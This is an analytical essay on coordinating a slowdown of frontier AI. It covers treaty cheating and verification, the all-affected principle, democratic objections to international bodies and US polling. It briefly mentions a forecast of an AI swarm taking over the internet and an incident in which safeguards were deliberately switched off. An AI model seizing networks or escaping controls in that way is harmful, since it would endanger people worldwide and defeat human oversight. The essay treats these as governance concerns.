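The most common practical objection is that China would sign and then cheat. American security agencies gave it some support in September, when they accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to copy the abilities of American models. China's Commerce Ministry replied that many AI companies use the technique, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The accusation shows how little the two governments trust each other, but not that China would break a treaty, since no treaty forbids the practice. Beijing could make the same objection about the United States, whose president has ruled out brakes on AI.

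How much the objection matters depends on how long a cheater could go undetected. No one can fine the United States or China, so the likeliest penalty is that the other side starts racing again. Suppose that the benefits in the prisoner's dilemma build up evenly over the life of an agreement, and that one country cheats for a fraction t of that time before the other notices and responds. The cheater gets:

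5t + 2(1 − t), which is less than 4 if t < 2/3.

On these numbers, a country doesn't benefit from cheating if the other country notices within the first two thirds of the agreement. That is a generous margin, but it depends on the benefits building up evenly. If AI can rapidly improve itself, a few months of hidden cheating might produce a lead that the other country never closes, so inspectors would have to detect it much sooner.

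Some limits are easier to check than others. The Continuations blog post *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China cap the gigawatts of new data centres each may build. The cap is crude, but satellites could help to check it. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be far harder to check because it concerns what researchers do with the computers they already have.

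Amodei proposes giving independent evaluators desks, badges and laptops inside AI companies, so that they can see whether a developer follows the practices it describes. An international version would need Chinese or neutral inspectors inside Anthropic and American or neutral ones inside DeepSeek. Giving these inspectors more access would also let them steal more. Amodei considers a full global pause unlikely because verification would be so difficult, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

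Researchers disagree about whether to start on this problem now. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want the US–China dialogue to stay a modest exchange of technical practice, without negotiations. They point to a stalled 2024 meeting in Geneva and want each delegation to include technical experts. IFP, a Washington think tank, would use the same dialogue to prepare verification measures and write joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities. IFP's plan makes more sense if a far-reaching agreement might be necessary, since governments can't build an inspection system during a crisis. The plan also commits neither government to a slowdown.

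Even successful cheating would not necessarily put China ahead. If Parrack's ratio is right, a training run that occupied all of America's AI chips for a month would occupy all of China's for nine months. Even if China pooled its chips while American companies competed with each other, an objection Parrack considers, American computing power would have to be split into nine equal parts for China to match any one of them. Smuggled chips, a failure of export controls, or a long American slowdown that China ignored would narrow the gap.

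### Harm to people who have no vote

The United States has about 4 percent of the world's people. If an American company trains a system that helps someone start a pandemic, or that takes over computer networks, most of the victims could be among the other 96 percent, who can't vote for the Congress that regulates the company. A treaty between the United States and China would still leave out nearly four fifths of humanity, even if it solved the coordination problem.

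The all-affected principle holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The political philosopher Robert Goodin gave the best-known modern defence in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). He points out that a vote can't settle who belongs to the original electorate, because someone would first have to decide who may vote on it. Countries usually define their electorates by territory or nationality. Goodin argues that this makes sense mainly because people who live together tend to affect each other's interests. If so, borders are only a rough guide to who should decide, and sometimes a bad one.

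Goodin counts as "affected" everyone whom any possible decision might affect, because the people whom the final decision affects depend on what the voters choose. Suppose Americans vote on whether to train a system that could harm people in Kenya. If only the people whom the final decision affects had a claim to vote, Kenyans would have one only if Americans chose to train the system, and they would learn this too late to vote.

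One objection is that this would give almost everyone a vote on almost everything. An American interest-rate decision affects borrowers in Brazil, and a French decision on farm subsidies affects growers in Senegal. Since the test covers anything voters could decide, even a local council that does little might need a global electorate. Goodin largely accepts this conclusion. For a world without a global electorate, he suggests second-best arrangements, such as limiting what a country may do to outsiders or making it compensate them.

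Many philosophers reject the principle partly for this reason. The main alternative, the all-subjected principle, gives a vote to those who must obey a law. Under it, a Kenyan has no claim to vote on American rules for training AI, however much she might suffer from them. Sarah Song argued in 2012 that the state is the proper boundary because democracy needs secure rights, solidarity and clear links between representatives and the people they represent, and states are the main providers of all three. Her argument is a serious objection to a world electorate, but a weaker one to the claim that Americans shouldn't put Kenyans in grave danger without their consent.

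In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey proposed limiting the principle by giving people power over a decision in proportion to their stake in it. A Kenyan has almost no stake in whether American schools use chatbots, but her stake in decisions about a system that could cause a global catastrophe is about as large as a Californian's. This would support an international body with authority only over catastrophic risks. Someone would still have to decide which risks are catastrophic, and governments would argue about it.

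International law can also protect outsiders without giving them a vote. In the *Trail Smelter* case, fumes from a smelter in British Columbia damaged crops and timber in the state of Washington. An arbitration tribunal ruled in 1941 that a state may not let its territory be used to cause serious injury by fumes in another state, and it imposed controls on the smelter. A similar duty for frontier AI would bind governments without anyone having to define a global electorate. But Washington's farmers could show damage that had already happened, and a court that waited for proof of an AI catastrophe would act too late. Rules on AI risks therefore have to cover harm that might happen, and the people who might suffer it have a much stronger claim to help write such rules than rules that apply only after damage is proven.

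None of this settles how fast AI should develop, because a majority of those affected might vote to slow it down or to speed it up. A council of governments would apply the all-affected principle only roughly, because it counts states instead of people. An assembly of citizens, such as the one Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang propose, is one attempt to apply it more closely.

### The cost of waiting

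A slowdown would also harm people. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Patients who die during a slowdown are affected as much as anyone, and most of them live outside the countries that would negotiate the agreement.

The dispute depends on whether pacing would lower the chance of disaster enough to justify the delay, and a rough calculation shows how much is enough. Suppose AI would bring equal benefits in each of the next 50 years, a disaster would end them for good, and pacing would lose one year of them. Pacing would then have to lower the chance of disaster by about 2 percentage points to make up for the lost year. A two-year delay would require about 4 points. In this calculation, leaving out the deaths that the disaster itself would cause favours racing,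 while counting a cure in 2070 as much as one in 2027 favours pacing.

Amodei thinks that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can learn far more from today's models than they could from those of 2023. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that he never explains how he gets from the July incident, in which OpenAI had deliberately switched off safeguards, to a swarm that takes over the internet within a year. This criticism of the forecast is fair, but the break-even point is low enough that a short slowdown could be worthwhile even if the forecast is wrong. Researchers would have to use the time well, however, and a slowdown that only let other developers catch up would have the drawbacks without the benefits.

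### National law, pledges and a coalition of democracies

A government that wants safer AI doesn't have to wait for a treaty. National law can solve the coordination problem among companies in one country, because the state can impose a penalty that makes pacing in each company's interest. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a US law for developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and meet a revenue or spending test. Under the proposal, an agency could block or withdraw models that pose unacceptable risks (The Decoder, *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*). In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that a law should also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement.

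Such a law would also protect some people abroad, since a safer American model is safer in Kenya too, and American voters could repeal it whenever they liked. But it wouldn't stop a Chinese laboratory from racing. The lead sponsors of three American state laws on frontier AI concede a similar limit in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), saying that coordinated pacing is probably the only adequate mechanism. They have reason to think well of their own laws, so the admission carries some weight.

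Voluntary pledges are quicker than binding agreements. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies, including Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, internal checks on those controls, outside audits and oversight by their boards. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

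Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that outside monitors do little without a government behind them. Amodei compares his embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks listen to supervisors because the state can punish them. Karpf is right if companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, because a pledge doesn't change the payoffs. If they are in an assurance game, evaluators who can credibly report that a rival is pacing its development may be enough. Holland & Knight warn that if companies went further and agreed to slow down together, American antitrust law could treat this as an agreement among competitors to restrict output. Even a voluntary slowdown may therefore need the government's help.

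Some critics also question Anthropic's motives. Il Foglio suspects the company of trying to raise its rivals' costs by asking governments to impose on everyone the rules it has already adopted. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai also think its safety campaign strengthens its market position. A rule can be good even if the company that wrote it profits from it, but the conflict of interest is a strong reason for someone other than the companies to write the rules.

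A coalition of democracies would have more power than pledges alone. Its members could bind each other by treaty, share inspectors and withhold chips and chipmaking machines from countries that raced. In the game, withholding chips lowers what China can gain by racing alone. Amodei wants to keep American export controls for this reason, and argues that a wider lead over the next three to five years would make it easier to negotiate limits later. That timetable is hard to reconcile with his warning about what AI agents might do within a year. He would, however, pursue narrower agreements with China in the meantime.

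The same controls make Beijing less willing to cooperate. According to KPBS, the state-run *Global Times* called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" aimed at containing China, and the Foreign Ministry accused him of fearmongering. If Chinese leaders believe that a slowdown is a trick to preserve the American lead, they will race, and each side's suspicions of the other will seem confirmed. A coalition could reduce this danger by publishing the limits it imposes on its own members and promising to relax its controls for any country that verifiably accepts the same limits. This would give China something to gain from pacing its AI development, which export controls alone don't.

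## What is the countermajoritarian objection, and does it hold against international bodies?

The objection began as an argument about American judges. The US Supreme Court can strike down laws it finds contrary to the Constitution, a power called judicial review. Its nine justices are unelected and serve for life. When they strike down an act of Congress, they defeat the people's current representatives, who can do very little about it. Alexander Bickel, a law professor at Yale, called this the "counter-majoritarian difficulty" in *The Least Dangerous Branch* (1962).

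The difficulty arises when elected politicians can't easily reverse a court's ruling. If a court misreads a tax law, Congress can pass a clearer one, but reversing a ruling on the Constitution normally requires an amendment, which takes two thirds of both houses and three quarters of the states. Bickel still supported judicial review. He thought that judges could defend lasting principles that politicians neglect under pressure, though he advised the Court to stay out of many disputes.

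### From Washington to Geneva

By the turn of the century, critics were making the same complaint about international bodies. Chander (2005), in *Globalization and Distrust*, parodies Bickel by imagining a people who need soothing because seven strangers in Geneva rule them. The seven were the members of the World Trade Organization's (WTO) Appellate Body, which heard final appeals in trade disputes. American conservatives disliked treaties on human rights and the environment, while progressives such as Lori Wallach, of the campaign group Public Citizen, disliked trade rules that limited national laws on food safety and pollution. Jed Rubenfeld, also at Yale, tied the complaint to his account of why governments built international law after 1945.

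As an argument, it has five premises:

1. A national majority is entitled to decide its country's policies, by electing a government and replacing it.
2. Some international bodies can oblige a country to follow a policy that its national majority rejects.
3. That majority can't remove the people who made the decision, or reverse the decision through ordinary politics.
4. Power that a national majority can neither remove nor reverse needs a special justification.
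5. No justification for international bodies is good enough.

Premises 1 to 4 imply only that such bodies have to justify themselves in some way other than by winning elections. It follows that they are illegitimate only if premise 5 is also accepted.

Bickel's objection is stronger against international judges in one respect and weaker in another. A Supreme Court justice is an American chosen by an elected president, while the United States shares the choice of a WTO judge with more than 160 other governments. But the WTO has no police, and its judges can't keep hearing appeals unless governments fill vacancies. In December 2019 the Appellate Body lost its quorum because the United States had refused for more than two years to approve new members, and it has heard no new appeals since.

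### Four complaints

People who call an international body undemocratic may mean any of four things. The first is that the body overrides today's majority. In *Hirst v. United Kingdom* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights, which is part of the Council of Europe, ruled that Britain couldn't take the vote away from every convicted prisoner. In February 2011, the House of Commons voted 234 to 22 to keep the ban, and polls suggested that most voters supported it.

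Critics may instead mean lock-in, in which a present government uses an international commitment to bind its successors. In 2016, Italy left the Energy Charter Treaty, which lets foreign investors take governments to arbitration. For 20 years after a country leaves, the treaty still protects investments made before it left, so Italian voters in 2035 will still be bound by duties that their parliament accepted in the 1990s. The conflict is between Italians at different times, since no foreign majority outvoted Italy.

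A body's powers can also grow beyond what anyone approved. World trade rules mostly concerned tariffs until the 1970s, and in 1995 they expanded to cover services. The United States agreed to open "other recreational services" to foreign companies, with an exception for sporting services. In 2003, the Caribbean country of Antigua and Barbuda argued that this promise covered internet gambling, which American law restricted. The United States replied that it had never agreed to this. Chander describes how a panel of three trade experts sided with Antigua, and in 2005 the Appellate Body agreed that the promise covered gambling. That may have been the correct reading of the words, but it was almost certainly not what members of Congress thought they were voting for.

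The last complaint is that governments nobody freely elected help to write the rules that bind democracies. In many bodies, their votes count as much as a democracy's.

One of these complaints can apply to a body without the others. A treaty between the United States and China that fixed a limit on AI training runs, with a short notice period for withdrawal and no agency, would involve an undemocratic partner but leave little room for drift or lock-in. A council of democracies that could lower the limit by majority vote would avoid the problem of an undemocratic partner but might still override a national majority every year.

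### Dahl's scepticism

Robert Dahl, a leading democratic theorist of the twentieth century, argued in a 1999 essay, "Can International Organizations Be Democratic? A Skeptic's View", that they can't, at least if democracy means that ordinary people have real control over policy. Much of his evidence was that even in democracies, citizens have little influence over foreign affairs. The issues are remote from their lives, they know less about them than about schools or taxes, and leaders usually decide first and seek support afterwards. Citizens will have even less control over an international organisation, because it answers to dozens of foreign ministries and they barely control their own.

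A larger electorate makes this worse because each voter has less influence. A Norwegian voter is one of about 4 million, but in an electorate of all the world's adults she would be one of more than 5 billion. Giving each country an equal vote would restore some of Norway's influence, but a Norwegian's vote would then count for far more than an Indian's. Dahl also doubted that people would accept serious sacrifices after being outvoted by strangers with whom they shared no political identity.

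He therefore preferred to call international organisations bureaucratic bargaining systems, in which officials and experts make deals within limits that governments and treaties set. He didn't want to abolish them. He thought they might be well worth having, but that their supporters should count the loss of popular control as a disadvantage and stop calling them democratic.

Dahl explained in 1994 why people might accept that loss of democratic control. Citizens have more influence in a small political unit, but sometimes only a larger one can deal with the problems they care about most. For example, when sulphur from British power stations was killing fish in Norwegian lakes, the Norwegian parliament could not stop it alone, however well it represented its voters. If a national government has little control over a problem, its citizens lose less than it seems when an international body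 makes the decisions.

### Who writes international law?

In "Democracy and International Human Rights Law" (2009), the American law professors John McGinnis and Ilya Somin argued that American lawmaking is better than the way the world makes human rights law, so international rules shouldn't displace the laws of a working democracy that hasn't adopted them. Their argument doesn't require American lawmaking to be good, and Somin has written at length about how little voters know.

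McGinnis restated the case in 2022 in *The Democratic Limits of International Human Rights Law*. International custom, according to McGinnis, is supposed to consist of what states generally do out of a sense of legal duty. Few people can survey the practice of nearly 200 states, so courts rely on experts, mostly law professors, who represent nobody and in the United States are well to the left of other lawyers. Some scholars would also count what governments merely say, for instance in UN General Assembly resolutions, which governments can vote for without consequence. The case also extends to "soft law", the guidance that international organisations produce. McGinnis's favourite example is the International Committee of the Red Cross, which interprets the laws of war. Its governing committee consists entirely of Swiss citizens and chooses its own new members.

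McGinnis does accept that international law should apply to Americans when Congress has made it part of their law by treaty or statute. Treaties need the approval of two thirds of the Senate, a larger majority than most American laws need. The Senate approves some treaties on the understanding that courts won't enforce them without further legislation. McGinnis thinks it is a mistake to treat these as binding domestic law until Congress passes that legislation.

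It also matters that the two authors are criticizing human rights law, which mostly tells a government how to treat people on its own territory. A democracy can make a good case that this is its own business. McGinnis has been much friendlier to rules on dealings between countries. In 2000 he and Mark Movsesian defended the WTO, arguing that free trade and democracy "share a common enemy" in lobbies that want protection from foreign competition.

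Most of McGinnis and Somin's objections therefore don't apply to a treaty that the Senate has approved on a danger that crosses borders. They apply more strongly to decisions that an international body later makes under delegated powers, because the Senate never reviewed those decisions.

Their point about undemocratic governments is weaker. McGinnis notes that communist states could block provisions they disliked in the main human rights treaties, so nobody knows what democracies would have written on their own. That worry is reasonable for a statement of shared values, but it makes little sense for an agreement on mutual restraint, where the undemocratic state is often the one you want to restrain. In 1963 the US Senate voted 80 to 19 for a treaty with the Soviet Union and Britain that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The Soviet government helped draft it, but this did not reduce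 American voters' control, because their senators could read the text and reject it.

### Limits that democracies already accept

A simple reply to the objection is that every democracy limits its majorities. Courts strike down laws and central banks set interest rates without asking voters. But these examples show only that some limits are acceptable, and other limits are bad.

Levitsky and Ziblatt (2025), in *When Should the Majority Rule?*, distinguish limits on majorities that enhance democracy from limits that subvert it. A limit enhances democracy if it protects individual liberties, such as free speech and the right to vote, or the democratic process itself, which a government could otherwise rig to stay in power. A limit subverts democracy if it stops whoever wins the most votes from governing, or stops a legislative majority from passing ordinary laws. Under this test, constitutional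 courts are usually acceptable, but Thailand's Senate in 2023 was not. The military had appointed its 250 members, who helped to keep the winning party's candidate from becoming prime minister although his coalition held 312 of the 500 elected seats.

Levitsky and Ziblatt write about national institutions, but their test also works on international ones. In the British prisoners' case, a foreign court overrode a vote of 234 to 22, but it did so to protect the right to vote. Under the test, the ruling is therefore a limit that enhances democracy, unless taking the vote from prisoners is a legitimate punishment. The test is much harder to pass for bodies that deal with trade, pollution or dangerous technology. Laws on these subjects are mostly ordinary laws, so a body that blocks them needs some other defence.

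Levitsky and Ziblatt count central banks as countermajoritarian, but mention in a note that the banks' defenders appeal to public goods and not to the rights of any minority. A government facing an election is tempted to cut interest rates for a quick boom and leave the inflation to its successor. Voters who know this may prefer to have rates set by someone who isn't running for office. The same reasoning could apply to an international body that governments set up to resist a temptation they share.

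How well the analogy holds depends on whether voters can take the power back. Congress created the Federal Reserve by statute and could abolish it the same way. EU treaties guarantee the European Central Bank's independence, and member states can change those treaties only unanimously. An independent central bank can serve voters, but its creators can also use it to restrain them. Levitsky and Ziblatt include an autonomous central bank among the devices that Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship in Chile used to protect itself against future majorities.

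Their evidence also counts against the stronger claim that binding international commitments hollow out democracy at home. They list Denmark, Finland, New Zealand, Norway and Sweden among the world's most majoritarian democracies. All five scored at least 97 out of 100 on Freedom House's 2024 index of political rights and civil liberties. Three of them belong to the EU, and Norway applies much of the EU's single-market law without a vote on it. A country can evidently accept many international commitments and remain about as democratic as any other, though this doesn't show that the commitments made these countries more democratic.

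Some scholars think the debate relies too much on the American case. Gathii (2019), in *Beyond Samuel Moyn's Countermajoritarian Difficulty as a Model of Global Judicial Review*, points out that Bickel's difficulty is compelling in the United States partly because the Constitution never mentions judicial review. The constitutions of South Africa and Kenya expressly give judges this power, and new democracies needed courts to help dismantle the old order. Gathii was responding to the historian Samuel Moyn, who fears judges more than majorities and thinks that elites, including human rights lawyers, too often rule over the majority.

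Gathii is right that an express grant of power matters. A power spelled out in a treaty has a stronger democratic basis than one that judges claimed for themselves. But a Kenyan who was a child when Kenya adopted its constitution in 2010 never approved the grant, so Gathii's point is a better answer to drift than to lock-in.

### Review, revise or reject

Chander would ask whether the people can still review, revise or reject an international rule through ordinary politics. This follows Bickel, who worried about whether voters can change a decision after someone has made it. Chander thinks that critics of international law ask the wrong question, which is whether foreigners are making decisions for Americans. Since foreigners often are, the answer always counts against international law.

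He argues that Americans still had a choice in Antigua's gambling case. The United States could negotiate a settlement with Antigua, keep its restrictions and let Antigua retaliate against American trade, or pay compensation. Governments have used the last two options. The EU kept its ban on hormone-treated beef after losing a WTO case, and the United States and Canada retaliated with duties on about $128 million of trade a year. When the United States lost a case about music royalties, it paid European copyright holders $3.3 million to cover three years.

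One critic, Phillip Trimble, replied that voters don't really control a decision if their country is punished for rejecting it. Chander answers that democracies make choices with significant downsides all the time. Another critic, Paul Stephan, called the right to leave a treaty an empty threat, because leaving would usually harm a country more than any one bad ruling. Chander thinks this shows only that the treaty benefits the country more than the ruling harms it.

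That answer is good when a country that leaves loses only the benefits of membership, since it ends up roughly where it would have been had it never joined, but it is poor when the other members add a penalty or the country has no tolerable alternative. In those cases, the country's decision to stay resembles a shopkeeper's decision to pay a gang for protection because refusing would be worse.

Chander himself concludes that the conditions the International Monetary Fund (IMF) attaches to its loans look "increasingly undemocratic" by his test. In 1997, Indonesia asked the IMF for help after its currency had fallen by 35 percent. The IMF, where five rich countries held about 39 percent of the votes, lent billions of dollars but demanded reforms well outside banking, in industries such as cloves, palm oil and wood. President Suharto signed the letter of intent in public, but the text stayed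 secret, so Indonesians couldn't review what he had agreed to. They could hardly reject it either, because foreign governments and lenders followed the IMF's decisions. Neighbouring Malaysia managed without an IMF programme, but its situation was different, and few countries would risk doing the same in a crisis.

The result of the test therefore depends on the country. Antigua claimed losses of $90 billion over three years, or $30 billion a year. The United States exported $127 million of goods to it in 2003, so even if Antigua had stopped buying American goods altogether, it would have recovered less than half a percent of its claimed annual losses. In 2007 arbitrators valued those losses at only $21 million a year and let Antigua suspend its protection of American intellectual property up to that amount. The United States kept its restrictions. Antigua, which has 68,000 people and depends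 on American tourists, could not have ignored a ruling against it so easily.

The argument has another weakness. John Jackson, a leading scholar of trade law, held that a country that loses a WTO case has a legal duty to comply, and can't permanently avoid it by offering compensation or accepting retaliation. If he was right, part of the freedom Chander describes is freedom to break the law. It would be strange to defend binding rules by saying that countries can ignore them. The argument would be sounder if it rested on a lawful right to withdraw.

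International law forbids genocide, slavery and torture whether or not a state consents. Chander defends such rules by drawing on John Hart Ely, whose *Democracy and Distrust* (1980) was the best-known answer to Bickel. Ely argued that unelected judges can serve democracy by keeping elections open and by protecting minorities whom the majority shuts out. Chander argues that most of the international bans likewise protect people whom a government has singled out for abuse and who can't rely on elections to stop it.

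Ely also discussed a case closer to the control of cross-border dangers. In 1819 the Supreme Court stopped Maryland from taxing a federally created bank, partly because the tax fell on people across the country who had no vote in Maryland. Maryland's majority was entitled to tax itself, because voters who dislike their taxes can vote out the legislators who imposed them, but it had no such claim to tax outsiders, who couldn't. A country that puts foreigners at risk is in a similar position, so on Ely's reasoning, a body that restrains it takes away nothing its majority had a right to.

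### Can an international body improve democracy at home?

Robert Keohane, Stephen Macedo and Andrew Moravcsik argued in "Democracy-Enhancing Multilateralism" (2009) that international bodies can make a country's own democracy work better by weakening special interests, protecting the rights of individuals and minorities, and improving public debate.

Trade shows how the first of these could work. Suppose an import quota on sugar costs each of 300 million people $5 a year and gives each of 5,000 growers an extra $200,000. Consumers lose $1.5 billion in total, and growers gain $1 billion. Few consumers would write to Congress over $5, but the growers have good reason to pay for lobbyists. A trade agreement that forbids such quotas helps the majority get what it would want if it were paying attention.

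International bodies are better known for protecting rights. In 1981, the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Northern Ireland's law criminalizing sex between men, and the British government changed the law the following year. International bodies can also improve public debate by requiring governments to give reasons and evidence for what they do, and by supplying evidence that no single government controls, as the UN's climate panel does.

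All this depends on what democracy means. Keohane and his co-authors mean constitutional democracy, in which rights and reasoned debate matter as well as votes. Someone who thinks democracy is simply majority rule will say that a court that protects a minority has done something good but not democratic.

In a 2011 dissent, Erik Gartzke and Megumi Naoi argued that international organisations are political too, and that organised interests don't disappear when a decision moves to an international body. The history of trade talks gives their argument some support. In the 1980s a group of large American companies, including Pfizer and IBM, campaigned to put patents and copyright into the world trade rules, and succeeded. After Japan agreed in 1993 to open its rice market slightly, its government promised a package worth about 6 trillion yen to its farmers, whose lobby the agreement was meant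 to weaken.

Keohane and his co-authors replied that they had said only that international bodies can improve democracy under some conditions, and that researchers should find out when they do. This is a fair account of their article, but it makes the argument less useful as a general defence, because each body has to show that it restrains lobbies more than it serves them.

The argument is also hard to combine with Chander's. A trade agreement can hold off the sugar growers only if it is hard for Congress to break when they complain. Chander says voters keep control because breaking one isn't that hard, and adds that a lobby which loses when the agreement is signed can later fight its enforcement. A body can't rely fully on both defences, because holding a government more firmly to its promises helps it resist lobbies but also makes it harder for a majority that has honestly changed its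 mind to get out of them.

### What survives

Premise 4, that power which a majority can neither remove nor reverse needs a special justification, holds almost without qualification. Even the defenders of international bodies accept it, since each tries to provide such a justification. Premise 2 also holds, but only for bodies with binding powers.

Premise 1 needs a limit, because a national majority has a strong claim to decide matters that mainly affect its own country but a much weaker one if it wants to silence its opponents or put foreigners in danger. Premise 3, that voters can't reverse the decision, is true of Indonesia in 1998 and mostly false of the United States in its dispute with Antigua. How far it holds depends on how much a country would lose by refusing and how long it would take to leave.

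Premise 5 is false as a general claim, because at least some bodies have a good enough justification. Each body therefore has to answer the objection, but the objection is not a reason to reject them all. The complaints a body can answer depend on the defence it uses.

| Reply | Overrides today's majority | Lock-in | Drift | Undemocratic partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The legislature approved the treaty (McGinnis and Somin's exemption) | Only at the time of approval | No | Only for duties written in the text | Mostly |
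| Democracies already limit majorities (Levitsky and Ziblatt) | Yes, for rights and fair elections; perhaps for public goods | No | No | No |
| Voters can review, revise or reject the rule (Chander) | Yes, if refusing is affordable | Yes, if refusing is affordable | Partly, by rejecting rulings that go too far | Partly, since a country can refuse whoever decided |
| The body improves democracy at home (Keohane, Macedo and Moravcsik) | Yes, if it really weakens lobbies or protects rights | No, because it relies on lock-in | No | No |

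The objection's critics have the weakest answers on drift, in which a body extends its powers a little at a time. Voters can approve a treaty's text and sometimes refuse a ruling, but neither gives them much control when no single step is worth a crisis. On this point, a treaty that fixed a limit on AI training and let only the members' parliaments change it would be much easier to defend than a council that could lower the limit on its own.

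## Do national majorities oppose international limits on frontier AI?

The countermajoritarian objection is strongest when an international body would stop voters from getting a policy they want. The most important case is the United States, whose companies build most frontier systems and whose government is the loudest opponent of global rules. American officials make the democratic objection, but it is a small part of what they say against such rules.

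### The American government's reasons

Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, has rejected global governance of AI at three international meetings. The first was a UN Security Council debate in September 2025, where many other speakers wanted formal limits on military AI, as Klare recounts in *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (2025). The others were a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and a Security Council meeting on 23 September 2026. The day before the Security Council meeting, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and that his government would "encourage it, not rein it in", according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

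Some of their reasons concern sovereignty. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration complained that international efforts had promoted cultural agendas at odds with American values, and that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, called the White House "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". But he also saw possible benefits in working with other countries on cyberattacks, deepfakes and threats to infrastructure, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’*. He objected more to delegation than to cooperation. In New Delhi, Kratsios described "real AI sovereignty" as owning and using the best technology, according to Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*. He was speaking at a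 session on American AI exports, so he was also promoting American technology to foreign buyers.

Most of the other reasons concern effectiveness. Kratsios told the Security Council in 2025 that broad regulation stifles innovation and encourages centralisation, making it more likely that someone will use AI "for tyranny and conquest" (United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*). In New Delhi he added that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies from competition and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy (Daily Tribune's *U.S. ‘totally’ rejects global AI governance*). By September 2026 he was also arguing that American measures already kept frontier AI safe, so there was no reason to pause. Trump's main concern was the race with China, which he said the United States was winning "by a lot" (MeriTalk's *White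 House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*).

These arguments may be right, but they have little to do with who should decide. If regulation stifles innovation, it will do so whether it comes from an act of Congress or a treaty.

Only one passage of Kratsios's September 2026 speech is directly about voters. Anews' *US totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence* (2026) quotes him as saying, "The American people's representatives will legislate and regulate on the American people's behalf," and reports that he told other governments to do the same for their own people. This is the countermajoritarian objection. It would be more persuasive if Congress had legislated, but by early December 2026 it had passed no general law on frontier AI. Three weeks before the speech, Kratsios had also urged the G20 countries to avoid writing entirely new AI regulations,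 according to Insurance Journal's *US Urges Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation at G20 Tech Meeting* (2026).

### What Americans think of international rules

The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) comes closest to the question among American polls from that year. The institute, which favours regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters online on 10 and 11 June. It asked whether the United States should work with other countries on shared safety standards for advanced AI, similar to agreements on nuclear technology or aviation. Respondents first read an argument for each side. The argument for standards was that AI risks cross borders and companies could otherwise move to countries with weaker rules. The argument against was that agreements could give foreign governments influence over American companies while China carried on without restrictions.

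The standards had 55% support, with 26% opposed and 19% unsure. Republicans favoured them by 49% to 33%, Democrats by 55% to 28%, and independents by 60% to 16%. Respondents had just read the sovereignty objection, so this is better evidence than a question that left it out would give. Even if all the unsure respondents had opposed the standards, supporters would have outnumbered opponents by 55% to 45%. But the margin of error was 4.2 points, and the majority would disappear if one supporter in ten changed sides.

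Shared international standards were slightly less popular with respondents than even the least popular version of US federal oversight. The AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight in eight different ways, and its summary, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), reports support ranging from 59% to 78%.

An earlier poll for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, is often cited as evidence of public support for limits. Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that 64% thought superhuman AI should either never be developed or not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, and that 73% wanted robust regulation. Asked who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, respondents included international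 scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific bodies among their top choices. Technology companies came fourth, according to the full results in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025).

The 2025 and 2026 results both suggest that Americans are open to an international role, but they can't show whether support has risen or fallen. The 2025 question mentioned no drawbacks, and someone who trusts international scientists may not trust a council of governments. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports an October 2026 Bryson Gillette poll in which over half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. Because this poll asked a different question, its result can't be read as a fall from the earlier 64%.

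In March and April 2025, the research organisation RAND asked 2,000 adults whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) analyse the responses in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among those who chose an institution, more than half picked a multinational or public–private partnership. The researchers treat "none of the above" as a sign of having no opinion, but some of these respondents may have firmly believed that nobody on the list deserved their trust.

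RAND also asked how important it was to monitor advanced AI and how worried people would be if China led the world in it. For each extra point out of ten that respondents gave to the importance of monitoring, their odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" were about 23% higher. For each extra point of worry about China, their odds of choosing the US government were about 14% higher, with no clear difference in their odds of choosing a multinational partnership. If these relationships are causal, politicians who talk mainly about China will make voters more inclined to trust the US government, and support for an international body will rise when the news is about accidents.

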